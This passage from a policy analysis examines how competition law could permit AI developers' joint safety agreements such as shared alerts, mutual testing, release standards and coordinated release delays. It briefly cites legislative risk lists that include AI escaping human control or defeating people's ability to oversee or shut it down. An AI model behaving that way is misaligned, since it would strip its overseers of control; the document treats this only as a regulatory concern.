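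The Article 210a exclusion has no fair share condition, so nobody has to calculate whether shoppers gain as much as they lose. The Chicken of Tomorrow agreement failed in the Netherlands because shoppers valued its measures at less than they cost. Under Article 210a, the companies would instead have to show that their standard was higher than the law required and that they could not reach it without removing ordinary chicken from the shelves. Since December 2023, producers can also ask the Commission for an opinion, which it must give within four months of a complete request.

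Authorities can still order companies to change or end an agreement from then on if it threatens to exclude competition or conflicts with the aims of the EU's farm policy. The national authority makes this decision for agreements covering one member state, and the Commission makes it for agreements covering more than one.

This model would be hard to copy for AI safety, although replacing an almost impossible calculation with a question about necessity looks attractive. Agriculture has a special position in the treaty. Under Article 42 TFEU, the competition rules apply to farming only to the extent that Parliament and the Council decide, and nothing similar exists for AI. Article 103 allows the Council to define the scope of Article 101 in particular branches of the economy, but the Council probably could not use this power to exclude agreements that the treaty prohibits, because a regulation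 ranks below the treaty.

### The Commission's informal guidance

The Commission made it easier in 2022 for companies to ask for informal guidance, but it did not issue its first two letters until 9 July 2025, nearly three years later, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025).

One letter went to APM Terminals and other port operators, who wanted to replace diesel container-moving machines with electric ones. They planned to set common technical specifications and buy some of the equipment together. The Commission had no objection, subject to safeguards that Slaughter and May's *EC issues guidance on sustainability agreement to reduce CO2 emissions* describes. Each operator must remain free to buy on its own, the operators must cap the volume they buy jointly, and they may exchange only the sensitive information strictly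 necessary for the agreement. The Commission published a version of the letter on 3 September, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025).

The other letter concerned a plan by BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and ThyssenKrupp to negotiate together for patent licences to technologies such as 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi, according to Linklaters' *New EU guidance*. These patents are "standard essential", meaning that nobody can build a product that follows the standard without using them. The Commission supported the plan.

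Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission Issues Informal Guidance On A Sustainability Agreement* takes the port letter as evidence that the Commission can offer practical reassurance. Paul Hastings' *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law* points out, however, that the letters do not bind anyone and give no immunity. They still carry more weight than a national authority's opinion, because the Commission is the body most likely to take up a large cross-border case and would be embarrassed to attack an agreement it had accepted in writing.

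Both agreements are between buyers. The port operators and carmakers want better terms for equipment and licences, and none of them promised to withhold anything from its own customers. The port letter is useful for the release standard because in it the Commission accepts common technical specifications among competitors. Its limits on information exchange could also be copied in a testing agreement. Neither letter indicates how the Commission would respond to a joint delay.

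### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, but the reform is behind schedule. It consulted the public from 10 July to 2 October 2025 and held a workshop that December, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports 73 responses from companies, law firms, associations and others. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, consult Parliament late that year and have the member states agree on the text from 2027. The Commission appears not to have published a proposal by early December 2026.

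The Commission mainly wants faster and more uniform enforcement, which is hard to combine with more freedom for national exemptions. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in February 2026 that she wanted to address the risk of fragmented enforcement (Bonini, 2026, *Competition*). National authorities have defended their independence in the reform, but the independence they want to keep is the right to be stricter. According to *EU countries defend power to hit abusive companies that don't dominate market* (Comte, 2025), the French, German and Austrian authorities are fighting for a provision that lets them punish companies that abuse smaller rivals without dominating the market.

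The reform could still help AI developers if it let companies apply for a finding under Article 10 and gave the Commission a deadline to answer. The reform could not remove the fair share condition, which is in the treaty. Even on the original timetable, developers would have waited until at least 2027 for new rules.

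## An Austrian-style statutory clause for AI safety

A legislature could adapt Austria's sustainability exemption for AI safety by adding one sentence to its competition act. The illustrative version below follows the Austrian wording. No legislature is known to have proposed it.

> Consumers shall also be deemed to receive a fair share where the gain from improving the production or distribution of goods, or from promoting technical or economic progress, contributes substantially to reducing systemic risks from general-purpose AI models.

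This sentence would do little for frontier developers in a national statute, because their agreements almost always affect trade between member states. To help them, it would have to be in an EU instrument that the treaty permits. Even then, developers would have to meet every condition that the sentence leaves in place.

### What the terms would mean

The word "also" keeps the ordinary exemption open to developers who can show that their own customers gain enough. The word "deemed" allows developers who cannot show this to prove a substantial contribution to safety instead.

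The word "gain" would exclude some agreements, as it does in Austria when producers reduce pollution only by making people buy less. Similarly, developers who only wait 90 days prevent misuse of the model during the delay, but the model is no safer when they release it. The delay agreement would qualify only if the developers used the time to build safeguards that the model would otherwise have lacked. Their promise not to release a model until its safeguards work fits that requirement better than their promise not to train a more capable one, unless they can show that the pause frees staff and computing power to make existing models safer.

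The term "systemic risk" comes from Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which defines it as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Borrowing the term would spare the legislature from inventing one, but the definition is very broad. Developers could argue that a joint policy on how their chatbots discuss elections reduces a systemic risk, and competition authorities would then have to judge political speech.

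A closed list would be narrower. A pending American bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), names six risks:

- theft or hostile use of AI by certain foreign states, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
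- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weak security that exposes a model to dangerous or foreign-directed access.

Developers could tell more easily whether their agreement qualified, although the legislature would have to amend the list when a new danger appeared.

The legislature would also have to decide what happens when an agreement reduces one risk and increases another. In Austria a serious ecological harm disqualifies an agreement whatever else it achieves. That would be too strict for AI safety, where many precautions involve this kind of trade-off. For example, a developer that tells two rivals about a flaw helps them fix it, but also increases the number of people who could leak it. The Senate bill has a more suitable rule that lets a court stop cooperation that is reasonably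 likely to increase the listed risks overall.

### "Substantially" without a tonne of carbon

The Austrian test of a substantial contribution is C ≥ H, and companies that cut emissions can estimate the benefit C by multiplying the tonnes by a price per tonne. The equivalent for AI safety is

d × L ≥ H

where d is the fall in the probability of a harmful event, L is the damage the event would cause and H is the harm to users. Neither d nor L has an official value. Safety tests don't supply one either. A model that fails three dangerous-capability tests instead of ten is presumably safer, but nobody knows how much less likely a disaster has become.

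Developers could instead calculate how far the risk would have to fall for the agreement to be worth its cost, and then argue that a fall of that size is credible.

Suppose the delay agreement costs users €2 billion, which is what 100,000 businesses would lose at €20,000 each. The event that the developers want to prevent would cause €500 billion of damage, and 40% of the benefit of preventing it would go to users. All these figures are invented. If only the users' benefits count, as under the European Commission's test, the agreement has to reduce the probability by

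2 ÷ (0.4 × 500) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

Under the clause everyone's benefits count, and the required fall is

2 ÷ 500 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

The advantage depends on how much of the benefit goes to users:

| Users' share of the benefit | Required fall if only users count | Required fall under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
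| 40% | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 80% | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 95% | 0.42 points | 0.4 points |

The table keeps the cost at €2 billion throughout, although more users would normally mean a higher total cost.

The clause makes almost no difference where nearly everyone uses AI. At a share of 95%, it lowers the requirement by about 0.02 points, which is far too little to measure. The share may already be high, because "consumers" in Article 101(3) includes indirect customers. Someone who never opens a chatbot may still have a bank or an insurer that uses a frontier model. By contrast, people who live beside a polluting factory may never buy anything made with its products.

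The clause could be more valuable if a court counted only customers in the EU, which has about 5% of the world's people. For a disaster that would hurt people everywhere, the users' share would then be around 5%, and without the clause the developers would need a fall of 8 points.

Uncertainty about d matters more than any of this. One expert might put the effect of a 90-day delay at 0.05 points and another at 5 points. The agreement fails both tests at 0.05 points and passes both at 5. With a user share of 40%, the clause changes the result only for estimates between 0.4 points and 1 point.

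The result also depends heavily on L. If the developers say the disaster would cost €50 trillion instead of €500 billion, the required fall under the clause shrinks to 0.004 points, and almost any safety agreement would pass. To prevent this, a legislature would need to set official values for the main kinds of disaster or limit the damage that companies may claim.

Finally, the agreement has to prevent the disaster, not just postpone it. Suppose the €500 billion disaster has a 10% chance of happening, which makes the expected loss €50 billion, and the delay only postpones it by 90 days. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the postponement is worth about €0.4 billion, much less than the €2 billion it costs.

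### The sample agreements under the Austrian test

With "systemic risk" in place of the ecological goal, the five conditions would apply to the sample agreements roughly as follows, in the order in which the Austrian authority examines them:

| Condition | Alert agreement | Testing agreement | Release standard | Delay agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Faster repairs | Dangers found before release | Fewer unsafe releases | Better safeguards, if the developers build them in time |
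| Indispensable | Usually, where publication would help attackers | Doubtful, if an independent tester could do the work | Plausible for tests beyond the legal minimum | Hard to show for a complete ban on release |
| Reduces systemic risk | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless outsiders fill the gap |
| Substantial | Easy, because the harm is slight | Probably | Depends on the cost of the tests | Needs a fall of 0.4 points in the example |
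| Residual competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

The alert agreement would pass but would rarely need the clause, because a careful exchange of alerts hardly restricts competition. Developers would normally get credit only for alerts that go beyond what the law already requires. As Felstead notes, the AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them.

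The testing agreement would probably fail the indispensability condition. An independent laboratory could test the models without learning anything it could use to compete with the developers. The developers would have to show that a rival's staff find dangers the laboratory misses.

The clause suits the release standard best. A developer that tests for longer than its rivals loses time to them, so a common minimum may achieve what no company would do alone. The standard also costs much less than a delay. If the tests cost users €100 million, they must reduce the probability of the same €500 billion disaster by 0.02 percentage points under the clause and 0.05 points without it. The standard might therefore pass with or without the clause, but the clause would spare developers from estimating how much of the benefit reaches their own customers.

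The delay agreement would benefit most from the clause, but it would also have the most trouble meeting the conditions that the clause doesn't change. For example, a complete ban on release may go further than necessary. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which had much stronger cyber capabilities than earlier ones, to trusted partners, who used it to improve their defences. A joint plan to release models first to trusted partners would restrict competition less than the sample agreement, which withholds them from everyone, and might also protect people better.

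The same article contains a good argument for coordination. An American executive order calls for a voluntary government review of 30 days before a frontier model is released, and the administration had reportedly considered 90. A developer that offered 90 days on its own would fall two months behind rivals that offered 30. An authority could object that the government should require the longer review, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

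### Proving that the risk falls

A developer can't cite a disaster that didn't happen as proof of an agreement's benefits. The Austrian authority also considers foreseeable changes in technology and regulation, so it would not count safeguards that competing developers would soon have added anyway.

The clause would favour agreements about familiar dangers, which are easier to assess, even though unprecedented dangers may be worse. Suppose early access to a model lets software companies repair 1,000 serious flaws before attackers can find them, and each flaw would have cost €3 million. The benefit is €3 billion, which exceeds the €2 billion cost of the delay. The developers could count the flaws and estimate the cost of each from past attacks, but no such record exists for AI that escapes human control.

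The guidelines of the Austrian authority, the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, allow cautious upper and lower limits in place of an exact value in many cases. Developers could argue that even the lowest credible estimate is above 0.4 points. That argument would work only if experts broadly agreed about catastrophic AI risk, which they do not.

### Limits on output

The clause changes only the fair share condition, so the delay agreement would still count as a limit on output, and the Austrian authority expects that such limits will hardly ever qualify for an exemption. A court that followed the stricter explanatory notes would reject the agreement without calculating its benefits.

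The developers could reply that, unlike polluters who cut production to raise prices, they are improving a product and will end the delay once they have done so. A legislature that accepted this argument should cover such delays explicitly, for instance by adding "including by temporarily delaying the release of a model". Otherwise the clause would mainly help agreements that already carry little legal risk. But the added words would permit a kind of agreement that competition law has good reason to distrust, so the clause would have to rely more on its other conditions to exclude harmful agreements.

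### Residual competition at a 70% share

The three developers' 70% share would not rule out an exemption, because even agreements that cover a whole industry can meet this condition in Austria. During the delay, the developers would still compete on price and on the models they already sell, and customers could buy from the suppliers that hold the other 30%.

On the other hand, customers choose between frontier models largely by their capabilities, and the agreement suspends competition on those capabilities. The developers would then have to argue that the loss of competition is temporary. The Austrian authority's example of an acceptable temporary loss, taken from the European Commission, is a limit on a product containing an unsustainable material while competitors introduce a substitute.

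A single 90-day delay could qualify on that basis, but repeated delays might not. If each developer finishes a more capable model every three months and holds each one back for 90 days, customers are permanently three months behind. The agreement would need to limit the number of delays or justify each new one separately.

### Developers outside the agreement

As in the Dutch coal case, outsiders could cancel the benefit, here by releasing similar models during the delay. If they undo half of the reduction, the three developers must initially reduce risk by 0.8 points to achieve a net reduction of 0.4. The delay could even increase risk overall, and Anthropic warns in an essay quoted by Felstead that if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, it "could leave everyone less safe".

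How serious this is depends on how far behind the outsiders are. According to Just Security, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Developers that far behind could not match a withheld model within 90 days, but they would close part of the gap, and some smaller rivals in the sample market may be much closer behind.

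A delay might also slow some outsiders down. Chinese developers have copied American models through "distillation", which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they cannot do this without access to the stronger model. The Austrian guidelines also let companies rely on positive effects on outsiders when arguing that an agreement is indispensable, so the three developers could point to safeguards that others later adopt. But they would have to support both arguments with evidence about companies they do not control.

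### Safety as a pretext

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting their position from competitors, and Hanley and Rao make a similar accusation. A delay could be profitable because it would give the slowest of the three developers time to catch up and let all of them keep selling older models without paying to replace them.

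The Austrian clause lets companies act mainly for profit as long as the benefit is real. This is sensible for pollution, which an outsider can measure, but riskier when the benefit is an estimate the companies supply themselves. Schinkel's criticism of counting outsiders' benefits also applies, since developers who need a fall of only 0.4 points have less reason to deliver a full point.

Several terms would make abuse harder. An independent evaluator could decide when the safeguards work, so that the developers could not prolong a profitable delay. The agreement could forbid them to raise the prices of existing models during the delay, or to discuss commercial plans. An authority could check afterwards whether they had spent the time on safeguards. The Austrian sentence contains none of these terms. The indispensability requirement would cover some of them, but a legislature could require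 them directly.

### American proposals for an exemption

Legislators and researchers in the United States have proposed several other ways to protect safety agreements. Felstead's 2025 survey begins with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already covers joint research and technical standard-setting. Courts must weigh the benefits and harms of such cooperation rather than condemn it automatically. Companies that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act covers research ventures only if they are based on a contract, and it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

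The second model in the survey is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, an American group, drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. Felstead supported the draft, which covered exchanging information and assistance but did not mention pauses.

Members of Congress then extended the idea to delays. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but it did not clearly protect the agreement to delay itself. The Senate bill, which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July with a companion bill in the House, explicitly exempts agreements for "delaying or otherwise limiting"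 the release, development or training of AI, so it would cover the sample delay agreement.

Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before a delay began, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the listed risks, and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The bill expressly keeps price fixing, market sharing and boycotts illegal, but only in its passage on exchanging information, so the purpose requirement would have to exclude them from agreements to delay. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might not learn that an agreement existed.

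Just Security published a defense of the bill by writers who had developed the Law Reform Institute's earlier proposal. The institute also advised the bill's sponsors. The article reports testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. This is more specific evidence of deterrence than a general request for clarity, though it comes from an industry body. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists Google and groups such as Encode AI as supporters of the bill.

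Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December. The cybersecurity law they are modelled on has an uncertain future too, because objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay the law's long-term renewal, as Roll Call reports.

Felstead considers a different solution the cleanest: a statutory duty to stop development at a given capability threshold.

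### Which of them a deeming rule resembles

| Approach | Does it cover a delay? | What the companies must show | Do customers' losses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeming clause | Only if it qualifies despite limiting output | A substantial reduction in risk, and the other conditions for exemption | Yes, against everyone's benefits |
| Amended research act | Yes, with Felstead's exception | Benefits that justify the restriction | Yes |
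| Law Reform Institute draft | No | A safety purpose | No |
| Senate bill | Yes | Notice, good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | No |
| Statutory duty to pause | Yes | That they complied | The legislature decides in advance |

The deeming clause is closest in technique to the research act, because both change one step of the legal test and leave the rest to the courts. But the research act prevents automatic condemnation, while the deeming clause changes whose benefits count. An American court weighing a pause under the amended act might still refuse to count the protection of people who buy nothing from the developers. Felstead observes that the catastrophic risks of AI fall largely on such people.

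The Senate bill resembles the clause in its subject but works more like the EU's exclusion for farming, because nobody has to weigh the benefits against what customers lose. Protection under the bill also depends mainly on the companies' purpose, whereas the Austrian clause requires results. Suppose three developers delay their models in good faith and the delay achieves nothing. The bill would protect them as long as the delay did not increase the risks, but the Austrian clause would not. If the delay instead greatly reduced the risks but the developers also hoped to protect their profits, they could satisfy the Austrian clause and lose the bill's protection.

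## Dutch-style and Greek-style administrative protection for AI safety

A competition authority can protect an agreement without new legislation by saying in advance that it sees no reason to act. AI developers can already ask ACM, the Greek authority or the European Commission for a non-binding view of a safety agreement, even though Constantin wrote in September 2026 that Europe "has nobody to ask" for the kind of waiver that Dario Amodei wanted from Washington.

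### What developers can ask for today

ACM's policy rule covers only sustainability, but ACM also has a general procedure for informal opinions on the laws it enforces. ACM (2019) set these criteria for a request:

- The legal question is new. No court, and neither ACM nor the Commission, has dealt with it or with a similar situation.
- The matter is important, for example because it involves large investments, directly affects many consumers or is prominent in public debate.
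- The companies have not yet concluded or carried out the agreement.
- ACM can answer from the information the companies supply, without investigating.
- The question is not hypothetical.

Frontier developers should easily meet the first two criteria. The third excludes cooperation that has already begun, such as the information exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, so developers could ask only about a new agreement. The alert agreement and the release standard fit the fourth criterion, because their legal risk depends mostly on their terms. An opinion on the delay agreement would require estimates of risk and of customers' losses that ACM could hardly accept without testing them.

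ACM can still decline a request if it lacks capacity, and it gives no opinion if the companies have a more obvious way to get clarity. It could therefore refer frontier developers to the Commission, whose informal guidance also covers novel questions outside sustainability.

The Dutch and Greek routes both still appear to be open. ACM still listed the 2019 procedure on its website in September 2025, and no replacement has been found. The Greek authority still listed its 2022 decision in April 2026. Under that decision, public security is one of the public interests that can justify a no-action letter.

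An opinion under the general Dutch procedure protects companies less than the policy rule does. The procedure contains no promise about fines, and ACM can later investigate and reach a different conclusion. A stone importer that follows ACM's advice on sustainability therefore gets more protection than an AI developer that follows its advice on safety.

### Agreements to comply with the AI Act

The first part of the Dutch policy rule protects companies that agree solely to comply with a precise and binding rule that authorities have not fully implemented or do not fully enforce. For AI safety, the obvious candidates are the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk:

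| Duty | Is it precise? | What could developers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | Yes | Very little, since each can comply alone |
| Test the model, including by attacking it, under standardised and up-to-date protocols | Partly, because developers choose the tests | To run the required tests and let an auditor check |
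| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Mostly, except for the deadline | To meet a common deadline |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Nothing that clearly qualifies |
| Keep the model and its hardware adequately secure | No | Nothing that clearly qualifies |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of the gaps. For example, it sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. The code is not binding, because signing it is voluntary and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, but ACM could use it as evidence of what the Act requires.

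Parts of the code also need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It focuses on the measure that defines four such responsibilities, because it most needs clarifying. Developers would do better to build an agreement around the reporting deadlines.

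The duties are binding, but enforcement has barely started. The Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching them only in August 2026, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test of this power. ACM could reasonably conclude that the duties are not yet fully enforced. That finding would be awkward because only the Commission enforces them, and it would become harder to defend each time the Commission acted. The EU also simplified some of its AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so an agreement would have to follow the amended text.

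The word "solely" excludes most of the sample agreements. The Act requires developers to report incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, but not to warn rivals or let them test their models. The release standard qualifies only to the extent that its tests implement the Act.

The delay agreement goes furthest beyond the rules. Under the code, signatories promise to release a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, but each sets its own criteria. An agreement to keep this promise might qualify, but one that sets a common capability threshold and a 90-day wait would not.

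### A Dutch exception for systemic risk

The second part of the policy rule covers agreements that go beyond existing duties to prevent environmental damage. An equivalent for AI might read:

> ACM will not continue investigating an agreement between AI developers that efficiently helps achieve a specific national or international objective for reducing a systemic risk from general-purpose AI models. It must be plausible that the developers need the agreement and that its safety benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm to competition. Their customers must belong to the group that benefits and receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits. Sufficient competition must remain.

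No authority is known to have proposed such a rule. ACM could adopt one without waiting for parliament.

AI safety lacks the official objective that this kind of protection needs. Governments have promised to cut greenhouse gases by stated amounts by stated years, but the AI Act sets no comparable target for systemic risk. If developers chose the target themselves, they would be choosing a public interest and making their customers pay for it, which is what ACM's Henk Don objected to in the coal case. A government could set a usable objective without a number, such as that no publicly available model may substantially help a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

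The EU may come closer to setting an official objective. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission President said the EU would convene AI companies to discuss how public authorities can help them pace frontier AI development. If those talks produced one, ACM could assess an agreement against it, but a general endorsement of slower development would be too vague for that.

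The "plausible" standard would make it easier for developers to deal with the problem of proof. In the earlier example, the delay agreement has to reduce the probability of a disaster by 0.4 percentage points for its benefits to equal its harm. Suppose three independent experts estimate the reduction at 0.2, 0.6 and 2 points. Developers might fail to prove that the reduction exceeds 0.4 points, but ACM could still find it plausible that it does. However, the benefits must also "sufficiently" outweigh the harm. If that meant twice the harm, the agreement would need a reduction of 0.8 points, and only one of the three estimates is that high. ACM has not yet had to decide how large the margin must be.

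The lower standard is also riskier for AI than for pollution, because nobody can later confirm that an agreement prevented a disaster. ACM could reduce this problem by asking for results it can check, such as the number of serious flaws the developers fixed during a delay.

The condition about customers is easier to meet because customers would share in the protection. If the delay produced benefits of €2 billion, equal to the loss, and customers received 40% of them, their share would be €800 million, which is surely appreciable. If they received 5%, their share would be €100 million, which might not be enough.

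### The testing agreement as a Greek application

Suppose the three developers apply for a Greek no-action letter on 11 January 2027 so that they can test each other's unreleased models. The sandbox is for sustainability, so they apply by email or through the authority's ordinary online services instead.

The applicants cite public security as the public interest, because a rival's staff, testing a model before release, might discover that it can help someone attack a power grid. They should also be able to show that the question is new, since no Greek or EU authority or court appears to have ruled on such tests. *Buist*, the American class action over the alleged slowdown pact, would not block the application, because it is not before the Hellenic Competition Commission or a Greek or EU court.

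The hardest entry condition to meet is major importance to the national economy. The developers would have to show how far Greek banks, hospitals or shipping companies depend on their models, and what a serious failure could cost.

The most useful evidence for the application would come from a trial. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and they could list any dangers that the other company's staff found but independent testers had missed. If the list is short, an independent laboratory can do the work and the agreement is not indispensable.

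The developers must mark their business secrets and supply a non-confidential summary. They should also submit the secrets separately, so that the application does not pass sensitive information between rivals.

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the staff decide by 8 February whether to examine the application, and they recommend an answer by 8 May. The president then has until 28 May to decide, 137 days after the application. New models appear faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so a 137-day procedure that began with the first release would have ended after the third.

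The developers therefore need a letter that covers a standing arrangement rather than a single model. But later models may have abilities that the authority never considered, and the president can revoke a letter when the facts change, so the letter should specify which changes matter. A new kind of test that reveals more of a model's design would justify another review, but a higher score on an existing test would not.

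The president could attach conditions such as these:

- Only a clean team, whose members do no commercial work, runs the tests, and only for listed dangers.
- The testers learn nothing about prices, customers or release dates, and cannot veto a release.
- An independent laboratory carries out every test that it can do equally well.
- Smaller developers can join on the same terms.
- The developers send the authority a record of the tests every six months.

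The third condition matters most because it limits mutual testing to cases where the agreement may be indispensable. It might leave the developers with a much smaller arrangement than they asked for.

An end date on the letter would force the authority to reassess a fast-moving market. Developers with a one-year letter would have to reapply after about seven and a half months, while an 18-month letter would give them more than a year. Renewal could fail, though, because the question must be new and the authority's first letter would already have answered it.

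An AI version of the procedure should waive the novelty requirement for renewals and require importance to public safety instead of importance to the national economy. The Greek authority could probably make both changes itself, because the competition act lets it set the criteria for letters after a public consultation. The authority should also promise not to use a company's documents against it if it withdraws its application or fails to get a letter. Otherwise the developers with the most serious doubts would have the strongest reason not to apply.

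### The four agreements under each route

| Agreement | ACM opinion today | Dutch rule for AI Act duties | Dutch exception for systemic risk | Greek letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert agreement | Good fit, if it is new | No, because the Act does not require alerts to rivals | Would qualify, but rarely needed | Possible, unless the question is too easy |
| Testing agreement | Possible | No, because the Act does not require mutual tests | Doubtful, if an independent tester could do the work | Possible, with strict conditions |
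| Release standard | Good fit | Yes, for tests the Act requires | Best fit, once an objective exists | Possible |
| Delay agreement | Poor fit, because ACM would have to investigate | No | Arguable | Very unlikely |

The Greek route is particularly bad for the delay agreement. A large developer might break the Greek ban on inviting competitors to limit technical development just by proposing the delay to its rivals, and a no-action letter cannot cover the invitation. The president would also have to explain in writing how an agreement to withhold better models gives customers a fair share of the benefits.

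The Dutch exception avoids the need for that explanation, since ACM would only decline to investigate further. But a promise to ignore a production limit covering 70% of the market would be a much bigger step than anything ACM has done for sustainability.

### Who would judge the safety claims

Competition authorities know how to assess whether a standard excludes small companies, but not whether a test would detect a dangerous model. One American antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) considers it "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies" to offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. This objection is weaker in Europe, because Article 101(3) already requires authorities to assess technical improvements. ACM commissioned outside modelling for the coal plan and could do the same for AI.

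The EU AI Office would be the best-informed adviser, because developers who have signed the Code of Practice send it reports on the risks of their models. But developers may not want to tell it about weaknesses, because it also enforces the AI Act and can start proceedings against them. A national safety institute without the power to impose fines might learn more from them. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical experience, but an EU authority could use it only as an outside adviser.

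Different bodies could supply the terms of the earlier test, d × L ≥ H. The AI Office or a safety institute would estimate d, the fall in the probability of a disaster. The competition authority would estimate H, the harm to customers, and check for less restrictive alternatives. Governments should set L, the damage to be assumed, because setting it involves political judgments about how to value lives.

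Neither national procedure requires this kind of consultation, so developers would choose their own experts unless the authority insisted on choosing them.

### Publication and capture

Publication makes an agreement visible to the customers and rivals it may harm, but details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. An authority can usually publish who belongs to the agreement, what they promise, how long it lasts and why competition law allows it, while keeping technical findings secret until the developers have repaired the flaws.

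A delay is harder to keep confidential because customers need to know that the developers have agreed to withhold better models. They may want to object, or wait before signing a long contract. If the developers cannot say publicly that they are delaying, an authority should be reluctant to protect them.

Large developers would have advantages in an administrative procedure. They know more about the models than the authority does, can afford months of correspondence, and can choose the most sympathetic of the EU's national authorities. Smaller rivals may first hear about the agreement when the authority publishes its opinion. An expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns of a long history of companies "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

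An authority could reduce this risk by publishing the proposal early and asking smaller developers and business customers for comments. A month for comments would lengthen the Greek procedure to more than five months, so it might be worth requiring only for release standards and delays, and not for alerts, which need speed more than consultation. Even Hanley and Rao, who call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, discuss how to structure safety talks between companies.

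### American business review letters

The closest American equivalent is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department says how it would respond to planned conduct. Felstead explains that the department normally says it does not presently intend to sue, says it will sue, or declines to say. Even if it says it does not presently intend to sue, it can later change its mind, as the Greek competition authority can after issuing a letter.

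Felstead found no legal obstacle to a request from AI developers, but knew of no such request by late 2025. Developers may have held back because the department could decline to state its intentions, which would leave them more uncertain and make the agency aware of their plan. Felstead suggests that the department invite requests if it wants more safety cooperation. An invitation would also help in Europe, especially in Greece, where the authority doesn't assess the merits of a request it refuses.

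General guidance would avoid the delay of individual letters. The American agencies' former guidelines created "safety zones" for certain agreements, including those whose members had a combined market share of 20% or less. Research agreements could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that these safety zones would help frontier developers and proposes a safe harbour specifically for AI safety research. A better precedent is a 2014 statement by the same agencies on sharing cybersecurity information. A similar European statement on AI alerts would let developers warn each other without waiting months for an opinion on a fairly easy question.

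Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a stronger administrative tool, which Felstead mentions but leaves for future research. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and may give those companies a defence in court against antitrust claims, which neither ACM nor the Greek authority can offer.

Experts disagree about how much more the companies need. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing American routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American think tank, told the agencies that their guidelines need updating and that no technology is a more notable example of why than AI. Most experts in the Chamber's survey opposed a statutory exemption but saw value in guidance or business review letters.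 One asked for "prompt (!) responses", which suggests that American companies also worry about delays.

The agencies may be less willing. Andrew Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, and Felstead took this as a sign that the Federal Trade Commission might write new ones under Ferguson. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. One expert in the Chamber's survey prefers guidance to legislation because agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance as technology changes. This flexibility is also the main weakness of guidance for developers planning years of joint work.
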